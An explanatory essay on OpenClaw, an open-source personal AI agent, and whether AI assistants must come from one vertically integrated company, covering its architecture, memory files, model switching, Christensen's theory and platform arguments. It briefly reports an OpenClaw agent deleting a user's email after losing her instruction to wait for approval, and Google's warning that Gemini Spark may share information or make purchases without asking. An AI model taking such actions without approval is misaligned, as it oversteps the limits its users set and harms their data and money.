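# OpenClaw and vertical integration in the AI assistant market

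## What OpenClaw is and what vertical integration means for an AI assistant

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people install on their own computer and use as a personal assistant. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with tools, such as sending an email, as well as answer questions. OpenClaw comes without a model, so the user connects either a large model that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI rents out over the internet or a model that runs on the user's own hardware. The user then gives the agent tasks by chat message. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. He joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a non-profit foundation now looks after the project. OpenAI is one of the foundation's donors, according to AI Engineer's *OpenClaw* profile.

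OpenClaw spread so fast that it reopened the business question of whether a useful assistant must come from one company that controls every part of it. IBM argued in January 2026 that it need not. That is a claim about engineering, and one company could still come to dominate the market for assistants even if an agent works well without a controlling vendor. Both the engineering question and the market question depend on what the parts of an assistant are and who supplies them.

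### From WhatsApp relay to personal assistant

Steinberger had spent 13 years building a company that made PDF software, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalls wanting a personal AI assistant since April 2025. He first tried loading all his WhatsApp messages into a model and asking it questions. He built the prototype that became OpenClaw in an hour. *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect* (Xiao, Zhao and Wu, 2026), an essay from the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, describes the prototype as little more than Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, connected to WhatsApp.

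The project has had five names, which Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a weblog on AI tools, recovered with a script from the history of its README file. It began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a "WhatsApp Relay", and became CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The subtitle first described a relay, then a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents" and, from 19 December, a "Personal AI Assistant". Steinberger explains the later names in OpenClaw's launch announcement. "Clawd" was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's model, and he used it until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. "Moltbot" came out of a 5 a.m. brainstorm and refers to the way lobsters shed their shells, but he never much liked it.

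By then the weekend project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and had drawn two million visitors in one week. Willison reported 196,000 stars and 600 contributors by mid-February. A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure attention, not use. Some people bought Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, to keep the agent running all day. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought one too, though he was wary of running OpenClaw itself and wanted to experiment with the wider class of programs like it, which he called "Claws". Willison defines the class as agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps, and can follow direct instructions and schedule tasks.

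It happened that winter partly because of the model. Xiao, Zhao and Wu credit Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that could chain tools together and recover from its own errors where earlier ones got stuck. They are investors arguing a thesis about where profits go, but one piece of their evidence is hard to dismiss. Anthropic's customers had begun using Claude Code for chores such as sorting folders, and in January 2026 Anthropic built its own product for such work, Claude Cowork. An independent programmer and a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) had built similar products on the same model within weeks of each other.

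### One request, step by step

If a user on a train sends "move my dentist appointment" over WhatsApp, the message goes to the Gateway, a program on the user's computer at home. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* page, one Gateway process holds all the chat connections (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage) and is the only program on the machine that opens a WhatsApp session. By default, only programs on the same computer can connect to it. To connect directly, a phone or second computer has to identify itself and get the user's approval. The Gateway then issues it a token for later connections.

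The Gateway decides which agent and conversation the message belongs to, and then a loop begins. The newsletter essay *OpenClaw Architecture* breaks this loop into five steps: load the context, call the model, run any tools the model calls, save any updates, and reply or stay silent.

Loading the context matters because a model starts each call with no information about the user. OpenClaw stores this information in ordinary text files. As OpenClaw's *Memory overview* puts it, "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk". USER.md holds stable preferences, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file for each day holds running notes. The first two load when a conversation starts, while older daily notes stay on disk until a search finds them. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Mac computers, reproduces the standing instructions that OpenClaw sends to its model,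 including one to search the memory files before answering anything about dates, people or preferences. For the dentist request, that search might find the clinic's name and a note that the user keeps Tuesday mornings free.

The context also includes a list of skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular task, and users can share it with each other. In OpenClaw it is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. To save space, the model at first gets only each skill's name, a short description and the location of the full text. By the formula in OpenClaw's documentation on skills, the list takes up 195 characters plus 97 for every skill, not counting names and descriptions. For the 53 skills in the *MacAgentBench* setup, that comes to 5,336 characters, or roughly 1,300 tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for models).

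The model receives the message, the memory and the list. It can only produce text, so to use a calendar it has to write a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs. OpenClaw runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The built-in tools Willison found in his installation included ones for reading and editing files, running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), searching the web and controlling a browser. With a calendar skill and the browser, the agent could find the appointment, open the clinic's booking page and read the free times. It might then send the user two of them over WhatsApp and wait for a reply. Once the user picks one, the loop runs again, and the agent changes the booking, corrects the calendar, adds a line to the day's notes and sends a confirmation.

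OpenClaw can also start this loop without a message from anyone. For most of 2026, it used a "heartbeat" to do this. OpenClaw's July documentation describes a run every 30 minutes, or every hour for users who signed in with Anthropic credentials. Each run worked through an optional checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which the developers later retired. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* guide, as of November 2026 a new installation has one scheduled job, the "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies a different interval. It waits until the agent is idle and messages the owner only if something needs attention. If the clinic emailed the next day to cancel the new slot, and the job's instructions covered the inbox, OpenClaw would tell the user without being asked.

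### The parts of an assistant

*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, treats OpenClaw as a single long-running program with five components. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) lists seven, counting the Gateway and the agent's main loop separately. When asking who controls an assistant, it helps to group those two as the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions and runs it step by step. Security controls should be listed separately because the party that sets them may not have written the harness.

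| Part | Its work in the dentist request | Who supplies it in OpenClaw | Who supplies it in a fully integrated product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the message and chooses each next step | A company that rents it out, or the user's own hardware running a downloaded model | The company, which trained it |
| Harness | Gathers the context, runs the tools, repeats the loop | The OpenClaw project | The company |
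| Memory | Holds the clinic's name and the user's habits | The user, in text files | The company, in the user's account |
| Tools | Reach the calendar and the booking page | OpenClaw and authors of skills; other firms run the services behind them | The company, with its own calendar, mail and browser |
| Interface | Carries the message and the reply | A messaging company, or OpenClaw's own apps | The company's app |
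| Place of execution | Runs the harness | The user's computer or a rented server | The company's data centre or device |
| Security controls | Determine whether the booking can change without approval | The user, with settings that OpenClaw provides | The company |

A rule saved in OpenClaw's memory, such as "ask me before cancelling anything", is only text to the model, which may ignore or lose it. OpenClaw's developers warn that memory "does not enforce policy" and direct users to approval settings and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code) for firm limits. One user, Summer Yue, watched the agent delete her email after it had lost her instruction to wait for approval.

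The interface can also be on a different device from the one that does the work. The user in the example types on a phone, while the work happens on a computer at home. That computer has to be on, and a laptop can't run scheduled checks while it is asleep. Claude Cowork had the same limitation when Anthropic added scheduled tasks in February 2026. Willison noted that they ran only while the computer was awake and the Claude app was open. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* documentation from October 2026 includes installation guides for the Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, and for rented servers from Microsoft Azure, Hetzner and others.

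### Vertical integration

Vertical integration is one company's control of successive stages in making and selling a product. An oil company that pumps crude, refines it and sells the petrol at its own stations is vertically integrated. Buying rival stations would be horizontal integration, because they all operate at the same stage. Vertical integration is a matter of degree, since a refinery might own a station, tie it to an exclusive contract, or sell to an independent station that buys from whichever refinery is cheapest.

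The table lists the successive parts of an AI assistant, and the fully integrated product in its last column is an ideal case. Claude Cowork comes fairly close. Anthropic controls the model, the agent loop and the billing, as Xiao, Zhao and Wu point out, and it also sets the limits on what Cowork can do. In early 2026, Cowork could work only in folders that the user had opened to it, and it asked for confirmation before destructive actions. But it worked on the user's own computer, under an operating system that Anthropic does not make. A platform company, such as Apple or Google, starts from the other end of the chain, with control of the devices, operating systems, messaging or accounts through which people use software.

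OpenClaw is like an independent petrol station, which may buy its fuel from a refinery that also owns the station across the road. When an OpenClaw user pays to use Claude, the money goes to Anthropic, which sells a competing product, Cowork.

### How independent OpenClaw is

OpenClaw is model-agnostic, so it can run on models from different companies. The project added support for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, when it announced its final name. Most users still rely on an outside company for their model. Xiao, Zhao and Wu reported in early 2026 that most users defaulted to premium rented models such as Claude Opus 4.5, and that the cheaper ones they tried often failed on complicated tasks. Open models have improved considerably since. Even so, the new setup process in version 2.0, released in August, began by looking for what a new user already had, and an existing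 ChatGPT or Claude subscription was first on its list.

Renting a model also limits the promise about data. Steinberger's launch slogan was "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." The files are stored on the user's machine, but each time the harness loads them into a rented model's context, it sends their text to the company that runs the model. The developers acknowledge this and advise anyone who wants memory processing to stay local to use a local model with local fallbacks.

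Sometimes a lab also supplies part of the harness. OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 describes modes in which the assistant passes work to Claude Code or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that program runs the steps. Memory is the easiest part to move. OpenClaw can import the notes that Claude Code and Codex keep on a user's disk, and because its own notes are plain text, a user can keep them when changing models.

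In a February explainer, Binns (2026) presented OpenClaw's use of existing chat apps such as WhatsApp and Discord as a convenience, because users need not keep a browser tab open. WhatsApp belongs to Meta and iMessage to Apple, and both companies have their own assistants. By August, though, most people were having their first conversation with OpenClaw in its own browser app, according to its version 2.0 announcement. A user who lost the WhatsApp connection could therefore still give the agent instructions through the browser.

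That user would lose the agent's access to the messages themselves. In an example from the same announcement, a brother asks over iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the user's email and answers him. The user can type that request in any app, but the agent needs access to iMessage to read the brother's question and reply there.

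## The case for an open agent that runs on any model

The claim that agents can work without one controlling vendor began with Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a principal research scientist at IBM. She made it in a few minutes of conversation on *OpenClaw (Clawdbot)* (2026), an episode of IBM's podcast *Mixture of Experts* released on 30 January. IBM notes on the episode's page that the opinions are the participants' own and not necessarily the company's. The "IBM argument" is therefore one researcher's view, which IBM's news site then turned into an article.

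### What IBM published

IBM published two versions of the article, both by staff writer Aili McConnon. The first was online by 31 January 2026, with a headline about an agent "testing the limits of vertical integration". The revised version, *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*, was online by 3 February, the date on a repost.

In both versions, El Maghraoui's central claim is that OpenClaw challenges the hypothesis that an autonomous agent can be reliable and safe only if its provider tightly controls the models, memory, tools, interface, execution layer and security. She called OpenClaw a "loose, open-source layer" and said that it could do a great deal once a user gave it full access to the computer. She said it showed that communities as well as large enterprises can create useful autonomous agents.

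"Vertical integration is important in certain domains because of the security aspect," she said, but in others it might matter less or not at all. She thought the risk was probably lower for personal use, especially on a separate device, but that at work a capable agent without proper controls could create major vulnerabilities.

The revision added Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people may only watch. It had opened on 28 January and, according to IBM, already had more than 1.5 million agents. The revision also added a forecast that workplaces were unlikely to adopt OpenClaw or Moltbook soon because, according to IBM distinguished engineer Chris Hay, both exposed users and their employers to too many security vulnerabilities. He still expected such messy experiments to help the industry work out what guardrails it needed.

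The second version dropped El Maghraoui's prediction that the agents that lasted would have "hybrid integration", meaning open, modular platforms that integrate deeply where they need to and can still run locally. In the first version, McConnon also wrote that many experts expected another fashionable agent to replace OpenClaw. These were the only predictions in either version about which agents would survive, and neither favoured a fully open one.

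IBM has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells consulting services and watsonx Orchestrate, a product for building business agents, and the article mentions its small Granite models. The revision describes IBM's partnership with Anthropic, announced in autumn 2025, under which IBM wrote a guide to secure business agents that Anthropic verified. The article encourages customers to believe that they can assemble an agent from separate parts and that they need professional help to do so safely, and IBM gains if they believe both. That is a reason to check the argument, which readers can do because it rests on a program whose code is public.

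### What one working agent can prove

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. If an autonomous agent could be useful only when one provider controlled all its parts, then no useful autonomous agent could combine parts from independent suppliers.
2. OpenClaw combines a model from one company, chat apps from others, and a harness and memory that none of them controls.
3. OpenClaw acts autonomously, and people find it useful.
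4. Therefore an autonomous agent can be useful without one provider controlling all its parts.

The logic is sound, because a single counterexample refutes a claim that something is necessary. OpenClaw's popularity doesn't strengthen the argument, which would work equally well if only a hundred people used the program, as long as it did their chores.

But the hypothesis El Maghraoui described was about reliability and safety, and these steps show only that OpenClaw is useful. Refuting it would require showing that OpenClaw is reliable and safe, which neither she nor Hay claimed. That is difficult because, as her remark about full system access suggests, the access that lets an agent rebook a dentist appointment also lets it delete an inbox.

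"Runs on any model" also overstates what the example of OpenClaw shows. OpenClaw took off when its users had Claude Opus 4.5, and a harness can accept every model on the market but work well with only a few. OpenClaw's release notes from September 2026 describe a setup step that checks whether a local model can use a tool at all before making it the default.

One example cannot show that open agents are better than integrated ones, or that they will win the market. A hobbyist who builds a working computer from parts proves that it can be done without Apple, but not that the result is better than a Mac or will outsell it. Xiao, Zhao and Wu compare OpenClaw with AutoGPT, a simple program from early 2023 that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. AutoGPT also went viral because of demonstrations in which it did market research and wrote code. They argue that such moments show what is possible long before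 it is clear who will profit from it.

### Claws as a layer of their own

The researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a reason to think OpenClaw was more than a lucky project by one unusually good programmer. In a short post that Willison (2026) reproduced in February in *Andrej Karpathy talks about “Claws”*, Karpathy wrote that agents had been a new layer on top of language models and that "Claws are now a new layer on top of LLM agents". The new layer takes orchestration, scheduling, context, tool calls and "a kind of persistence" a step further. For example, OpenClaw runs scheduled checks without a message from the user.

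Karpathy listed five smaller claws that already existed: NanoClaw, nanobot, zeroclaw, ironclaw and picoclaw. NanoClaw's core was about 4,000 lines of code, short enough for him to understand and audit. By default, NanoClaw ran everything in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer.

If one person can read the whole core of a claw, the engineering case is considerably stronger, because a lab can't keep rivals out by making the layer too difficult or expensive to build. But a lab can also easily copy such a layer and sell it with its own model. Karpathy described the software as a stack of layers, and one company can own all of them.

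### From engineering to competition policy

*OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) uses the engineering point to argue for regulation. Jack FitzGerald, who had worked on AI and competition policy at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that opposes monopolies, published the essay on 11 May 2026. He concludes that lock-in is "a design choice, not a technical reality". His first example is OpenClaw's Gateway, which manages the user's connections and memory on the user's own device, so the user can change the model without starting over. He also points to the products that followed, including Xiaomi's Miclaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which adds security tools to OpenClaw and accepts models other than Nvidia's.

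He wants the choice made differently because of the power an integrated assistant gives the company that owns it. Gemini can search a user's photos and read group chats, and ChatGPT can connect to medical records, so one company ends up with a profile that data brokers once had to piece together. The company can also steer people towards its own products. Google was fined €2.4 billion for doing this in search, where it placed rival shopping services below its own. FitzGerald observes that a search page at least lists some alternatives, whereas an agent often gives a single recommendation. The longer an assistant spends learning someone's habits, the more that person loses by leaving.

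FitzGerald proposes that regulators make gatekeepers, the companies whose platforms others need to reach users, give rivals meaningful access. He also proposes a right for users to export their memories, chat histories and uploaded files in standard, human-readable formats. He thinks projects like OpenClaw "cannot offer a viable alternative" without compulsory access. Meta, for example, blocked rival assistants from WhatsApp until the Italian and European authorities stepped in.

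FitzGerald therefore agrees with El Maghraoui about the engineering and is pessimistic about the market. He also concedes that modular agents make security harder, because users take on work that a single provider would otherwise do.

Rotating between model companies, which he suggests so that none of them sees everything, protects users' privacy less than it seems to. OpenClaw sends its saved notes on the user to whichever rented model is in use, so each company gets the same summary of the user, even if it sees only a third of the requests. His other suggestion, using a local model for sensitive tasks, does avoid the problem.

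### What survives a change of model

A user who has already signed in to OpenAI can switch OpenClaw from Claude to ChatGPT with one command, `openclaw models set openai-codex/gpt-5.3-codex`, according to Travis Media's *How to Switch OpenClaw from Claude to ChatGPT (And Why Everyone Is)*. *ROSClaw* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots through OpenClaw, explains that little else has to change because OpenClaw translates each company's format for tool calls into a common one. Many users had a reason to switch that spring, when Anthropic limited the use of Claude subscriptions in outside agents. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) gave them instructions for moving to open models.

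An OpenClaw agent's memory files, skills and connections to email and calendar stay in place when the user switches models. So does SOUL.md, the file that describes the agent's personality, which does a lot to keep the agent recognisable. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 OpenClaw agents that ran on Moltbook for a week. Four agents that differed only in their model averaged between 96 words a post (GPT 5.4) and 216 (Claude Opus 4.7). Another four that shared a model but had different SOUL.md files averaged between 9 and 261. The study ran only one agent for each setting, and it measured style, not whether the agents did a job well.

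A new model may not use the saved files as well as the old one did, and memory is the clearest case. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, read 48 invented histories and write notes on them. Each model then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's. Qwen's accuracy fell from 47% with its own notes to 34% with Llama's, while Llama's rose from 38% to 48% with Qwen's. Most of the errors came from facts that the model writing the notes had left out, and rephrasing the notes to suit the model reading them did not help.

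If larger models behave the same way, someone who upgrades OpenClaw from a weak model to a strong one keeps the weak model's patchy notes. Goyal and Ray found that rewriting the notes could not repair them. Qwen rebuilt good notes from the original history in 34 of the 48 cases, at a median cost of about 76 cents, but Llama hit its output limit every time. OpenClaw keeps activity logs on the user's device, according to FitzGerald, so some users may have the history needed to rebuild their notes.

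How much a user loses by abandoning an assistant's memory also depends on how well that memory worked. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, tested assistants on long series of tasks for the same imaginary users. With OpenClaw's own memory, the agent fully completed 15% of the sessions that required tools. It completed 22% with Claude Code's memory and 84% in a reference condition with near-perfect recall. This weakens FitzGerald's worry about lock-in, at least for now, because a user loses less by abandoning a memory that works so poorly.

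Evidence is mixed on whether a skill that works with one model will work with another. In *SkillCraft* (2026), skills written by Claude succeeded every time on all four models tested, though on only eight tasks. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), Lan, Wang and colleagues found that a skill that greatly helped a strong model gave a weak one little benefit and sometimes made it worse. They suspect that the strong model fills in steps that the instructions leave out. The skills in *SkillCraft* were executable combinations of tools, which leave the model less to fill in. By the same reasoning, any scripts in an OpenClaw skill will probably work more reliably across models than its written instructions.

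Instructions that a user has tuned for one model carry a similar risk. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that when prompts tuned for one model were used unchanged on others, scores on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt that most improved the model it was written for made five of the seven others worse. Managing email is very different from solving chess puzzles, but an OpenClaw user who has spent months adjusting instructions for Claude should expect to adjust some of them again after switching models.

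Habits also carry over, because a model that inherits a record of earlier work tends to copy its predecessor's approach. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through linked series of shopping, travel and search tasks. When a small Qwen model took over from a larger one, it picked up the larger model's more detailed search queries and completed more tasks than it did alone. The larger model got worse when it inherited the small one's history.

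Whether a summary works better than the full history depends on the direction of the switch. When the agent switched from the small model to the large one, it completed 24% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 30% with a summary. When it switched from the large model to the small one, it completed 29% with the full history and 15% with a summary. Choi and colleagues put the history directly into the model's context, so their results apply best to an OpenClaw conversation that is still running when the user changes models.

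Switching in the middle of a task is worse still. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a stronger model that took over a weaker one's unfinished work closed less than half of the quality gap between them, 47% for a pair of Claude models and 36% for a pair from OpenAI. The stronger model did better when it did not see the weaker model's work.

FitzGerald is right that users can change OpenClaw's model without starting over, but they will have to do some testing and repair. Moving from a weak model to a stronger one takes more of this work than moving the other way.

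### Leaving the harness, and leaving a vendor

Leaving OpenClaw is harder than changing its model. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) explains that agent systems tie the way they write, store and retrieve memories to one harness, so moving to another means rewriting that logic or translating the files. OpenClaw users therefore escape dependence on a lab partly by depending on OpenClaw, though this dependence is milder because the notes are plain text and the code is open. If the project changes for the worse, users can keep running an old version.

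People who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude directly can already partly exercise FitzGerald's right to export. *PromptPET* (2026) describes a growing number of systems that let users import, export and transfer memory. However, *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) notes that the three companies' memory features share no schema, or agreed set of fields for recording facts. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside services, covers how to transfer memories but not how to represent their meaning.

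Goyal and Ray's experiment suggests that this gap matters. When both models recorded facts in a fixed schema, changing which model did the recording changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. But Goyal and Ray had designed the schema around the facts in their invented histories, and nobody has a list of the facts in a real person's life. Their results also support FitzGerald's inclusion of chat histories in the right to export, since notes alone could not make up for what the first model had left out.

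Even a perfect export would contain only what the old assistant knew. The new assistant would still need permission to read the user's mail and messages. FitzGerald relies on his other remedy, access to the gatekeepers' platforms, for that permission.

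## The case for assistants built by one company

FitzGerald wants regulators to open up the large platforms because he expects their owners to win otherwise. Other writers also expect integrated assistants to win, for two reasons that favour different companies. One is based on the model and favours the labs that train the best ones, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The other is based on the accounts and devices people already use, and favours Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Both are mainly predictions about who will keep the customers and the profit, so they could come true even if OpenClaw works well.

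### The argument from the model

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, made the argument from the model in *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026), an article about whether investors were overpaying for AI. He had thought they were, but he explains that agents changed his mind.

Thompson begins with Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which met little fanfare. Claude Code, running on that model, did not seem able to finish tasks that took hours until December. He attributes the improvement to the harness, which runs the programs an agent writes and returns the results so the model can try again if a program fails. He writes that the compelling thing about Opus 4.5 was "not the model release itself" but changes to Claude Code.

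Thompson concludes that the fit between model and harness distinguishes a good agent. He then argues that companies earn little from parts that buyers can swap freely, because rivals compete the price down, and more from parts that work best together. Apple, for example, can charge more for its computers and phones because they come with Apple's software. If an agent is a model and a harness that work best together, the profit should go to companies that make both. In March, he thought those companies were Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had a strong model but, in his view, no compelling harness yet.

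Thompson's main evidence was Microsoft, which had been describing models as interchangeable. That month it announced a business subscription called E7 at $99 per user per month, twice the price of its previous top tier, along with an agent called Copilot Cowork. Thompson described the agent as essentially Claude Cowork for companies, running in the cloud with access to the customer's data. It ran only on Anthropic's models, which he read as an admission that, "at least for now", Microsoft could not both sell a good enough agent and stay model-agnostic.

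Thompson's other example was Apple. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, reported in January that Apple would use Google's Gemini models for the new Siri, which Apple had demonstrated in 2024 and then failed to build. Another analyst, Horace Dediu, thought this was brilliant because Apple would pay about $1 billion a year instead of spending $100 billion on its own models, and could change supplier whenever a better model appeared. Thompson replied that this made sense for chatbots, but that for an agent Apple would have to write a harness around another company's model, which Microsoft had just decided against. He saw no reason to think Apple would do it better. He allowed that consumers might not care much about agents, in which case Apple would be fine.

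The Microsoft example held for about six months. In June, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Stratechery in *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that the company would have a harness "independent of these models". Thompson added a note that he could find no documentation for running Copilot Cowork on another company's models. By September, customers could choose the model. In *Frontier Overhangs*, a September article in Thompson and Sharp's *2026.46* (2026), Thompson says he has "wavered" on the importance of the labs' harnesses. He had also built a harness himself and found it very difficult but doable.

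Even in March, Copilot Cowork was an odd example of integration because two companies supplied it. Anthropic provided the matched model and harness, and Microsoft provided the data, permissions and customers.

Apple's experience was closer to Thompson's prediction. He wrote in October that the new Siri was more capable than the old one but much slower, and that it made more mistakes on basic tasks. But Apple had first tried to build the models itself, and those never shipped. Because Apple struggled with both arrangements, it is hard to blame the new Siri's problems on the licensed model.

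### Could a lab give its harness away?

Thompson shows that the harness matters, but not that the company that trained the model should write it. Dave Beckett, a programmer who had spent nine months trying coding agents, also thought the harness was crucial, but he expected the winners to treat the model as a component. In *The Harness Is The Product (and Other Hot Takes)*, Beckett (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better in Cursor, a coding program then owned by an independent company, than in OpenAI's own ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a weak comparison, though, because OpenAI's managers had realised that their coding agent, Codex, did many tasks better, according to a news report quoted by Benn (2026) in *Your agent will be your undoing*.

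Training is a better reason for a lab to write the harness. The lab can train its model in the harness it will be sold with, rewarding successful attempts, so that the model learns to use those tools. Benn, whose essay warns software companies against building agents, quotes a Meta research paper that suggests, as future work, to "co-evolve the harness and the model weights". He concludes that specialised agents do well at first but later lose to a general harness designed alongside its model. The paper's best-known result is less helpful to the labs' case. Changing only the harness produced up to a sixfold difference in performance on the same benchmark, and a company can write a better harness for a model it doesn't own.

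Microsoft is doing this kind of training too, even though Nadella argues for interchangeable models. He told Thompson that Microsoft's own MAI models train in its harness by default, and that he wants a line of models Microsoft controls "end-to-end".

If Anthropic published all the code of Claude Code, performance would not give users a reason to get the whole assistant from Anthropic. Competitors would copy the code, which would erase any advantage that lay in it. An advantage from training the model with that harness would survive, because no other company would have such a model, but any assistant could rent the model, run the published harness and perform just as well. OpenClaw already comes close to this when it passes a job to Claude Code or Codex and keeps the memory and chat connections itself.

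The labs have a commercial reason to keep the assistant anyway. Thompson thinks they have an "economic imperative" to own the product that people use directly, because a lab that only supplies models is easy to replace. Companies that own only the harness are vulnerable too. Cursor was making more than $2 billion a year when it sold itself to SpaceX for $60 billion, and Benn thinks it sold mainly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all building coding agents. The labs' commercial motives help predict what they will do, but are not evidence that users get a better assistant.

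### Christensen's theory

Thompson's rule about profit comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who studied why successful companies fail. Christensen explained the theory at a 2004 conference on open-source business, and Dediu's website, Asymco, published the transcript as *Ten years ago* (2014).

Christensen said that integrated companies win while a product is not yet good enough for its customers. Engineers who build from standard parts have to keep to the interfaces between them, and every fixed interface rules out some designs that would have performed better. In the early years of computing, customers needed all the performance they could get, and a company could not make one part of a computer without making the rest. IBM made all the parts itself, and it had 70% of the market and 95% of the profit.

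But products usually improve faster than people can make use of the improvements. Car makers keep offering better engines, even though traffic laws keep drivers from using all of their power. Once a product is good enough, customers stop paying extra for performance and instead want speed, convenience and a version that suits them exactly. Modular products then have the advantage, because their makers can replace one part without redesigning the others.

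Profit moves to whichever part of a product still limits performance. IBM outsourced the operating system and processor for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft and Intel then captured most of the industry's profit, as Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden recount in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*. Christensen later generalized this into a law, which Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Netflix and the Conservation of Attractive Profits*. Under that law, when modularity destroys the profit at one stage of an industry, an opportunity to earn it with a proprietary product usually appears at a neighbouring stage.

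Christensen called the first IBM PCs "prematurely modular". They crashed a lot, while Macs, which Apple designed as a whole, rarely did. Users who have seen OpenClaw lose an instruction may think the same of it. Yet the PC improved until it was good enough, and Apple's computers became a niche product. So if integrated assistants are more reliable in 2026, that is only weak evidence about which kind most people will use in ten years.

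The theory has a poor record with consumer products. Christensen predicted that the iPod's success would not last and that the iPhone would not succeed. Thompson argues in *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* (Stratechery, 2013) that the theory rests on purchases by businesses, which compare features and prices. He says consumers value ease of use, and no product can be too easy to use. Dediu, one of Christensen's most prominent defenders, conceded that the theory needed adapting for consumer technology, according to *Apple and the crisis of disruption* (Fortune, 2014).

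If Thompson was right in 2013, integrated personal assistants could keep their advantage long after models become good enough. OpenClaw users have to install the program, connect their accounts and keep everything working, and a better model doesn't remove all of that work.

Apple's later history also shows that a company can earn most of a market's profit without having most of its users. Thompson writes that Apple captures nearly all the profit in PCs and smartphones, though he acknowledged in 2013 that a large majority of consumers did not value its products or could not afford them. Open agents, like Apple's competitors, could have most of the users and still earn very little.

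### Are personal agents good enough yet?

By September, Thompson thought that models had become good enough for some customers to choose on other grounds. Anthropic had required anyone using its Fable model to let it keep their data for at least a month. Business customers objected, usage stayed fairly low, and Anthropic dropped the requirement with Fable 5.1. Thompson infers that customers no longer felt they had to have the best model whatever the terms. But a bank or hospital may have rules that forbid it from accepting such a requirement, even if it wants a better model.

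As further evidence, he called Meta's agent, Muse, the best personal agent he had tried "by a significant margin", even though Meta's model was not state of the art. One reviewer's preference is weak evidence, but this one counts against his own argument in March that the labs' integration of model and harness would decide which agents were best.

An agent with a good enough model may still not be good enough, because Christensen's condition includes reliability. Google warned users that its agent, Gemini Spark, "may do things like share your info or make purchases without asking", as Hildebrandt (2026) reports in *Gemini Spark Begins Broader US Rollout Today*.

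The answer also depends on the customer. Christensen stressed that every market has demanding and undemanding customers, and that a product becomes good enough for some of them years before it is good enough for others. A programmer can test an agent's code before using it, but someone who asks an agent to pay a bill may not discover a mistake until after the payment has gone through.

The parts of an agent are probably at different stages too. In memory tests by Qin and colleagues, agents did far better with near-perfect recall, which suggests that their main weakness was what they knew about the user, not the model's ability to do the work. If that is generally true, Christensen's theory no longer favours the labs. He pointed out that PC makers designed their machines around the processor while the processor was the weak part. In the BlackBerry, an early smartphone, the weak part was the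 device, so the processor had to fit the device. By the same logic, if an assistant's weak part is what it knows and can access, the advantage goes to the company that builds the harness around the user's accounts and history and treats the model as a replaceable part.

### The argument from the platform

Thompson had reached much the same position by 28 September. "Models are relatively substitutable," he wrote in *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, but an agent works better the more it knows about its user and the more logins and files it can reach. Because this knowledge and access also make an agent hard to leave, he expected most people and most companies to have only one. He thought Meta and Microsoft were the best placed to supply these agents, because Meta reaches nearly every person on earth and Microsoft nearly every employee.

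Before OpenClaw can move a dentist appointment, its user has to install the Gateway, choose a model, link WhatsApp and connect a calendar. Someone who keeps their calendar and mail with Google has already given it most of what an assistant needs. In January, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which draws on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, according to Evans. AInauten's *As AI gets better, it reveals an empty promise* reports that two people who later reviewed Gemini Spark found it had the name of one reviewer's dog and the first name of the other's wife, although neither had explicitly told Google.

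Microsoft makes this argument to businesses. Jared Spataro, a vice president, said the company's always-on agent, Autopilot, "shows up where people already work", in Outlook, Teams and documents, and understands how the customer's organisation works. Dediu makes a similar case for Apple. He expects the winners to be the companies that "own the customer" rather than those that build the models.

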